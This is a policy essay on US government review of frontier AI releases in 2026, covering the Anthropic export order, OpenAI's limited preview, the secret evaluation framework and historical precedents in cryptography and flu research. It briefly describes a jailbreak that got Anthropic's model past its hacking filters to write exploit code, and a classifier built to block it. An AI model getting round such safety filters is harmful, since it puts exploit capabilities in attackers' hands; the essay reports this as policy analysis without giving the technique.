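Critics came from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the decision disappointing. Theresa Payton, chief information officer in George W. Bush's White House, told Mitchell that the government could have both security and transparency. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that the benchmark might need to be secret but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works." In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini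 (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the approach contrary to the rule of law.

Officials have also restricted what the public learns about test results. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Despite the pause, CAISI and AISI later published their assessment of Kimi K3.

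### The fight over seven pages

Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, filed a FOIA request for the framework within days. Hammond argued that the National Cyber Director's office and the agencies involved have no executive privilege, and that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records." Protect Democracy sent its own requests to four offices on August 7 and sued on September 1.

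*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says the government first handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal basis for both programs. On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the office refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

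Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying list of withheld records, which covers 30 records and 60 pages.

| Withheld record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 pages | Classified; protected by the 2015 Act; internal deliberation |
| A draft of the executive order, dated May 24 | 7 pages | Internal deliberation |
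| 28 messages to AI companies naming cleared partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | Classified; protected by the 2015 Act; confidential business information |

The government has the strongest case for withholding the messages. They draw on customer lists that companies supplied in confidence, which Exemption 4 is meant to protect, and publishing them would show attackers which organizations to break into for early access to a model. The draft order is also a typical deliberative document, but it is the only record the government cites of its legal authority for both programs.

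Withholding the framework itself is harder to defend. An official had implied on August 3 that it was unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official directs it, and the government would have to explain why it had already shown the contents to company staff. The 2015 Act protects threat information that companies send to the government, but the government sent the framework to companies. The exemption for deliberation normally ends when an agency adopts a final policy, so Hammond's point about finality looks sound, though a claim of privilege for advice to the president could complicate it. No court appears to have ruled yet.

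A court could order partial release, because FOIA requires agencies to hand over any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government says none of the 60 pages contains such a part.

Officials did not let companies scan or photograph the final framework at the August meeting, so those that saw it have no copy and rely on memory, Axios reported. Those companies had commented on an earlier draft, but a developer that was not invited has to decide whether to hand over its weights without knowing what the NSA may do with them.

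## How did voluntary review come to decide releases in the summer of 2026?

Officials and developers were bargaining over individual releases two months before the August framework existed. In June 2026 the US government held back new models from Anthropic by a legal order and from OpenAI by a request. Both companies hosted their models, so they could limit or withdraw them at any time.

### Three days of Fable 5

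Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about Fable 5's launch date and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company also worked with the government to attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Fable 5 had therefore already been through something like the voluntary review that the June 2 order described.

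Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past the filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

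There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. Herrera and Nolan describe a slightly softer demand, to fix the jailbreak or remove the models.

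Anthropic did neither in time. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone, including its Glasswing partners.

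### The letter and the reason behind it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department sends such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

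The letter relied on two provisions, one covering exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, and another allowing interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd to apply the first to foreigners of every nationality. It also doubts that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can still copy the model's abilities through distillation. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

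Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic inferred that the jailbreak was the cause and called it narrow, saying that other public models could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had only asked questions that defenders normally ask. Officials insisted that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail Anthropic's first statement left out. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. This supports Anthropic's view of the jailbreak, although Anthropic ran the tests itself.

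The jailbreak may not have been the only cause. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that would get Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that this damaged trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over the department's decision to label it a "supply chain risk".

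### Protests from security experts and Congress

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organized an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media later reported more than 100. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) describes a letter from more than 30 people, apparently the same letter when it had fewer signatures.

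The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. They called models in Mythos's class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said the jailbreak had only let people check code for security problems. By their reasoning, a hospital's security firm lost a tool for finding weaknesses, while an attacker could switch to a similarly capable model.

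Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting the controls. They also asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to pause the model voluntarily, and whether open-weight models still in public use had the same abilities.

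Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. By June 16 the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts think no current model can meet.

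The models returned in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols and releases. The letter also reserved Lutnick's right to change the licence terms "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

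On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often. Many Mythos 5 users waited longer, because on June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for the rest of its Glasswing partners.

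According to the June 30 letter lifting the controls, Anthropic also committed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on releasing "current and future models", in the words of Cyber Security News (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms are undisclosed and that Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them.

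### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26, but the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked it to start with a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick had also spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had, in Axios's words, "tested and approved" the model.

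A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI described the capability more modestly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that Sol, the strongest of the three models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The limit on release also applied to the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI rated Terra about equal to GPT-5.5, which was already public.

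When OpenAI announced the preview, it said it was limiting access at the government's request. It added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and others. Altman posted that the limited launch was "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

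It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that it sent a list. Axios had reported the day before that the partners would be "government-approved", and Fortune (2026) also wrote that the government had to clear customers. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at around 20.

During the preview, CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The June 2 order, by contrast, implied that the government would finish its review before any partner got access.

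On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". OpenAI announced late that night that it would release the models on July 9, and it did, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms. A White House official rejected the description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. But OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

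Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were, so outsiders can't judge whether the wait made the models safer.

### What refusal would have cost

| Step | Who acted | Authority | Cost of refusing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand that Anthropic fix or withdraw its models, June 12 | Administration officials, by phone | None reported | The export order, a few hours later | None, because Anthropic did not comply |
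| Export order, June 12 | The Commerce Secretary | Export control law | Civil and criminal penalties | 14 days for Mythos 5 at approved organizations, 19 for Fable 5 |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | Two White House offices | None reported; OpenAI called its compliance voluntary | No legal penalty; possibly an order like Anthropic's | 13 days |

Of the two companies, only Anthropic is known to have refused an informal demand, and the order followed the same day. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official also said that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration.

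OpenAI received its request within two weeks of that order. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it, and Axios's source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI also had its own reason to agree, since it called the preview the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

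### What developers did differently afterwards

Before June 12, Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling officials about launches in advance, and Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years. Anthropic gave notice of Fable 5 and launched it when nobody objected. After June 12, OpenAI also gave notice, but it withheld access from most of its customers until its talks with officials were over.

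Anthropic then expanded what it offers the government. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised earlier access to the models and their safeguards, with its engineers working alongside the testers. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, give officials its threat reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. Altman expected OpenAI's next release to go "much smoother" because the company now understood the process.

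There is less evidence about other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting in August, among them Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the voluntary framework. That suggests they were willing to submit models, but it does not show how much notice they now give or whether they would delay a launch if officials asked.

### Releases from August onward

The August framework was supposed to replace these improvised talks. A month later, companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models, sources told Axios.

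OpenAI also released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages from September 3, so that the first organizations to get it could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed this release to test the model further, after finding that it might reach the "critical" level for hacking in the company's internal safety rules. Neither account mentions a government request.

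That looks more like Anthropic's original handling of Mythos Preview than like the GPT-5.6 launch. But officials may have privately asked OpenAI to stage the release, or OpenAI may have done so partly to avoid being asked. Anthropic, Meta and Google also updated their leading models that week, and Axios mentions no government hold on any of them. Because the framework and the reviews under it are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether officials passed a launch quickly or never saw it. The autumn launches are therefore poor evidence either that the pressure had eased or that it had become routine.

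### The same pressure on an open-weight release

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9 instead of hosting the model, people around the world would already have had copies that Anthropic couldn't switch off when Lutnick's letter arrived three days later. The export rules also exempt widely disseminated software, as Harvard Law Review points out. Kimi K2.7 could produce the demonstration at issue in June, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it throughout the 19 days Fable 5 was offline.

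De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that Anthropic's customers discovered without warning that the government could cut off a critical supplier. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have lost access to the model.

Officials can therefore put pressure on an open-weight release only before the developer publishes the weights. They could make the kind of request they made to OpenAI, asking the developer to host the model for selected partners and keep the weights private for a while. They would need to know the release date in advance, but the reported August framework covers only closed models, so it gives them no regular way to learn that date.

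They would also have less to negotiate about. Anthropic got Fable 5 back partly by adding a classifier that ran on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't offer that safeguard and could only change the model itself or keep the weights private.

In June, officials could agree to a release knowing they could change their minds, and Lutnick reserved that right in both letters to Anthropic. The right would be of little use once a model's weights were public, so an official unsure about an open-weight model has more reason to ask for a wait longer than the 13 days OpenAI accepted.

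## What happened when governments asked to see research before it was published?

Cryptographers in the 1970s and flu researchers in 2011 were in much the same position as a developer about to publish weights. Nobody could take back their results after publication, and officials without clear power to forbid it asked them to wait or to leave things out.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets anyone scramble a message with the recipient's published key so that only the recipient can unscramble it. Until then the NSA had a near-monopoly on American cryptography. The agency regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), although the researchers had used no secret material. Hellman had tried not to interfere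 with the agency's work, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers, warning that it might be breaking the arms export rules, which covered cryptography. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought that publishing was legal. By Hellman's account, he added that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him. That October, Hellman presented two students' papers for them at a conference, because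 the university could defend a professor more easily, and the government took no action.

The next intervention was official. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep secret an encryption device he had applied to patent, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not tell him how long the order would last or how to appeal. The government withdrew the order that June, after protests and press coverage.

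Inman wanted a stronger law. Some people feared that the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little," he said in a speech quoted in Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984) recounts that in May 1978 the Justice Department had advised the president's science adviser that it was unconstitutional to use the existing export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas. Inman's proposal for new legislation made no progress in Congress, so he turned to voluntary review.

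### The study group's plan

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

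In February 1981 the group recommended a trial in which authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would not have to take part, or to comply if they did.

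Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. According to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, Davida also thought poorly protected businesses were a greater danger to the country than published research.

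A committee advising the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the research, wanted authors only to notify the NSA rather than consult it. If the NSA objected, it could go to court, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*. An author who has only notified an agency isn't waiting for its opinion, so publishing doesn't look like defiance.

### How often the NSA asked for changes

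The NSA objected to few papers. Wallerstein reports that about 46 had gone through the procedure by 1982. The agency thought two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases to the authors' satisfaction. Landau gives a total of 35 papers for the same year but also reports two requests. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500 papers. The agency no longer gave exact figures, saying only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At the agency's request, at least one researcher had not published. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 percent of submissions (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). At that rate it would have objected to about 35 of the first 500.

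These figures don't show how many authors submitted nothing. Pierce thought in 1984 that the system had already failed, because most of the researchers it was meant for ignored it. But he relied on a book from 1982, when the system was about a year old. More than 500 papers in seven years is about 70 a year, which is respectable for a field that had published fewer than 100 a year at the start.

The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, would slip through, and it disliked reviewing papers that journals were already considering.

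### How the practice faded

The trial was supposed to last two years, but nobody ended it. A panel of the computing society ACM (1994) found it still running, with few requests for changes and no lasting chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reached the same conclusion, but it cites the ACM panel, so it adds little independent evidence. Inman, however, told Corrigan-Gibbs that review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had grown rapidly. Both accounts may be right, since the procedure could have remained in place after it stopped mattering.

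An episode in 1989 shows how the NSA lost influence over what was published. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977, had written a paper at Xerox on fast encryption in software. Xerox executives said that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not appear, although the agency said it had no record of a review. Xerox didn't publish the paper, but John Gilmore, a computer consultant, had received a copy from one of Merkle's reviewers and sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, noted that Xerox had handed out copies for months before the NSA heard of the paper, and that no law let the agency stop him. He also alleged that the NSA had threatened to take its business away from Xerox, which the company denied.

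By then the agency was relying instead on reviewing applications for research grants and helping to keep the strongest methods out of the official standards that most companies followed. Inman later said that foreign governments had adopted the published methods more slowly than he had feared.

### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

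The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board, made up mostly of outside scientists and security specialists, can only give advice. On December 20, 2011, officials announced that the board had recommended publishing the papers' general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals agreed to wait while the government looked for a way to give those details to the health officials and flu researchers who needed them.

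Officials never found a workable way to share details held back from a paper. US export rules generally exempt research meant for open publication, but the withheld details could lose that exemption. Freedom of information requests were another worry. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mainly by flu researchers and health officials, concluded that publishing in full after a delay would be better than publishing in part.

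The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and supporters of publication argued that the details would help health workers recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. The board now backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, about four and a half months after the board's first advice, and *Science* published Fouchier's in late June, about six months after that advice.

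### The Dutch licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. EU rules restrict exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, including know-how for producing certain dangerous viruses. The Dutch government decided that sending the revised paper to *Science*, in Washington, was such an export. Fouchier first said he would send it without a licence, which could have led to a prison sentence. He then applied under protest and received the licence in late April 2012.

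The Erasmus center went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. It relied on exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court read the exemptions narrowly and sided with the government. An appeals court set that judgment aside in July 2015, but only because the center had already received the licence and so had no remaining stake in the case. The appeals court did not decide whether a scientist needs a licence to publish such work.

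### What decided the outcomes

In both cases, legal powers changed how researchers behaved, though they never permanently stopped a paper. A letter with no official standing led Hellman's students not to present their papers themselves. The Dutch licence requirement was legally binding, and Fouchier gave up his plan to defy it. That requirement came from a trade law rather than from the American board whose advice had drawn the attention. Similarly, the US government used export law against Anthropic in June 2026 rather than its new voluntary order.

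The NSA had much less power over papers than over patents, so it needed authors' goodwill. In January 1987 the Army had the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on a method of proving identity, invented by three Israeli scientists who had been lecturing on it since the previous summer. Colleagues telephoned the NSA, and the government lifted the order within two days. One of the three, Adi Shamir, publicly thanked the agency for its help. Landau suggests the NSA helped because it could follow the field far more easily if researchers kept sending it their papers. A reviewer that depends on authors' goodwill can ask for changes only rarely. The biosecurity board likewise needed the journals to cooperate, and the journals had agreed to wait on the understanding that a way to share the details would follow.

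Voluntary secrecy also fails when the same information is available from someone who has not agreed to withhold it. Pierce describes how American reporters agreed to withhold military information during the First World War. The scheme largely failed because publications outside it printed the information. A similar effort worked better in the Second World War, when the government issued a narrow code that listed what to leave out. Hellman never got such a list from the NSA, just as most developers today have not seen the US framework.

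A research grant set the clearest deadline in either case. In December 1980 the NSF funded Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of a widely used public-key system, on condition that he show it any results that might need classification and hold back publication during a review. He had to wait only if the government finished the review within 60 days. The study group's plan promised only a prompt answer, but the journal was considering the paper at the same time, so a slow answer from the NSA would have come too late. The biosecurity board's advice had no end date, and the papers went unpublished until the board changed its mind. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers promised to pause experiments like those in the papers for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

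Davida feared that voluntary review would become compulsory. That did not happen for cryptography papers, but it came closer to happening for flu research. In March 2012, as the board was meeting, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to review risky research they funded on certain germs and toxins.

### A paper with a paragraph missing

The NSA could ask an author to cut a passage, and the biosecurity board could propose publishing a result without its method. Authors could agree to such requests more easily because the rest of the paper would still be useful and they would still get credit for it. Developers normally publish a model's weights whole, and nobody can find and delete just the few numbers that hold its hacking ability. A reviewer worried about a finished model will therefore usually ask the developer to delay publication or not publish at all, and the developer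 has much more reason to refuse than those authors had.

Readers of a paper also need time and skill to use it. Repeating Fouchier's work required a laboratory, the virus and years of training. People can use model weights the day they are published, so a mistaken decision to publish leaves less time to prepare.

Papers were easier to review than AI models are. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that cryptography was a special case, with a few dozen researchers, few troublesome papers and an agency that understood the subject thoroughly. An NSA mathematician could find out what was in a paper by reading it, whereas testers have to discover what a model can do and may miss something. If they find a danger and the developer retrains the model to remove it, they have to test the new version too.

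## When does a review without a veto amount to licensing?

The June 2026 order leaves a developer free to release a model that officials dislike. Critics reply that no prudent company would use that freedom. Their argument has three premises:

- The officials who review a model, or their colleagues, have other powers over its developer.
- The developer can't tell when they will use those powers.
- Refusing to wait would probably cost the developer more than waiting.

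If all three are true, the developer waits until officials are satisfied, and a polite request has the same effect as a licensing law.

### Powers, uncertainty and the price of refusal

American officials have other powers over developers. CAISI, which tests models, is part of the Commerce Department, whose Secretary used an export order to stop Anthropic's models. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, needs the same department's permission to sell advanced chips in China. But governments have some power over every large company, and companies still turn down official requests. A small laboratory has less to fear if it only publishes weights, has no federal contracts and needs no export licences.

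There is also good evidence that developers can't predict how officials will act. A critic in RealClearMarkets (2026) complained that the order doesn't specify which models it covers, how officials will evaluate them or how they will choose trusted partners, which leaves officials wide discretion to design the process and later change it. Anthropic faced a more serious problem than vague rules. The export order came after officials had reportedly raised no objection to Fable 5's launch date, so developers can't assume that a lack of objection means consent.

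Uncertainty matters less than the critics' argument implies, because a developer certain of punishment would also wait. To release freely, a developer needs confidence that officials won't punish it for refusing. The order's disclaimer doesn't provide that confidence, because it rules out licensing under only one section and leaves every other law in place.

Whether refusal costs more than delay depends on the numbers. Suppose officials ask for a wait of t days, and each day costs the developer c. The developer thinks there is a probability p that refusing would bring a penalty, which would cost it L. Waiting is then the better choice if

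p × L > c × t.

OpenAI waited 13 days, and Fable 5 was offline for 19. If a day offline hurt a developer as much as a day's delay, waiting would make sense only if the developer thought a penalty was at least 68 percent likely (13 ÷ 19). If a day offline hurt three times as much, because customers who had built on the model lost it without warning, the threshold would drop to 23 percent.

Nobody can take published weights offline, so the penalty for an open-weight release would have to be a fine or damage to the developer's other business. But a company that gives its model away may lose few sales by publishing later, so a mild threat could be enough to hold back the release, especially if the company makes most of its money elsewhere.

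The government keeps its other powers however the window is designed, although testers who don't hold those powers could run the review. Officials could reduce the uncertainty by publicly committing not to penalize a refusal. A firm end date would limit what developers lose by waiting, so more of them might agree to wait, but they would be waiting for a date instead of an official's approval.

### What outsiders could observe

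Outsiders can't see whether a company is afraid, but any of four kinds of event would suggest that a review has become a licence: developers hold releases until an official approves them, deadlines pass and the models still don't come out, officials penalize a developer that refuses, or officials attach conditions unrelated to the review's purpose.

| Sign | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June and July 2026 | Cryptography papers, from 1981 | H5N1 papers, 2011–12 |
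|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release held until an official says yes | Yes, by legal order | Yes, though the White House denied giving permission | Rarely; at least one researcher did not publish | Yes, until the advisory board changed its mind |
| Deadline passes without release | No deadline | No deadline | No fixed deadline for most papers | No deadline for the papers |
| Penalty after refusal | Export order the same day | Not tested, because OpenAI agreed | None known; one alleged threat, which the company denied | Nobody defied the board; Dutch law threatened prison |
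| Unrelated conditions | Unclear, because the terms are secret | Unclear, because the changes are secret | None known | None known |

A held release is weak evidence by itself that a review amounts to licensing. The journals held back the flu papers on the advice of a board that had no power to block publication, and editors can follow advice because they think it is good.

A penalty is stronger evidence, but officials can impose one only if somebody refuses. If every developer obeyed, a strict licensing system would look from outside like voluntary cooperation. The most informative event would therefore be a release that went ahead over an official objection without a penalty for the developer. Something close to this happened in cryptography, when John Gilmore distributed the Xerox paper to thousands of sites after the company had withheld it. Anthropic, the only AI developer known to have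 refused an official demand in 2026, received an export order within hours. That is one case, and officials had other grievances against Anthropic, but it points toward licensing.

No review is publicly known to have tested the deadline. The June order allows 30 days for government access, and OpenAI's case took 13, which is some evidence against calling the review licensing. If a developer were still holding back a finished model on day 45 because the government had not replied, the review would look more like licensing than ordinary cooperation.

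There is only limited evidence on unrelated conditions. Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "current and future models" went well beyond the jailbreak that had started the dispute, though it still concerned security. The limit on GPT-5.6 also covered Terra, which OpenAI rated about equal to a model already on sale. In October, Conner asked whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a rule could keep models away from spies or give American negotiators something to trade.

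By these signs, Anthropic and OpenAI faced something very like licensing in June and early July. It is unclear whether they still did in the autumn, when no hold became public. The framework has not been tried on open-weight developers, and MacCarthy (2026) attributes their exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Any claim about how the pressure would work on an open-weight release is therefore an inference from two companies that host their models.

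### Fear, advantage or ordinary cooperation

Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He sees the export order as an implicit threat to every later model. He says OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's troubles once before, when it signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate its own.

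Conner worries most about what a president could do with such a system in secret. Officials could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. They could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political output. Conner doesn't claim that any of this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. His opponents can object that he is generalizing from two companies and four weeks, but that is hard to check because later reviews were secret.

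The law professor Benton Heath thinks companies cooperate more for gain than out of fear. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), he applies the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea of a chokepoint, a point in a network where whoever is in control can decide who gets through. The June order does not define a "trusted partner" or limit how long partners' early access may last, so Heath concludes that a model could stay indefinitely with the government and a few favored firms. Leading developers would gain official backing and a way to keep competitors out. He notes that the law firm A&O Shearman was soon advising companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for selection.

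On this view, a developer that refuses loses a privilege rather than being penalized, though that loss could still be enough to make it wait. Heath wrote within days of the order, however, and later events fit his account only in part. He notes that officials can also use chokepoints to punish opponents, which could describe the export order against Anthropic, a company the administration had been feuding with for months. OpenAI fits his account less well, since it called its own limited launch bad news and opened GPT-5.6 to everyone as soon as it could. Open-weight developers have even less reason to want a place in the circle of partners, since publication ends every partner's advantage. His account fits better if the companies seeking influence sell closed models and would like their open competitors to wait.

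Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects to the review being voluntary. She argues in Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that officials have already built most of what a mandatory system would need. Testers can check fairly objectively whether a model exploits a software flaw, whereas many of AI's other dangers are hard to measure. A voluntary system, she writes, can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", such as a reckless laboratory, one under a foreign adversary's control, or one that cooperates today but changes its mind next year.

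She is right that de facto pressure works worst on the developers who matter most, because a company with no American business has little to lose. But even with an objective test, officials have to choose how much hacking ability is too much, and a developer would find it hard to challenge a classified threshold. If the test finds no working attack, a better-equipped attacker might still find one. Congress would have to decide what happens in those doubtful cases, and whether officials could only delay a release or also forbid it.

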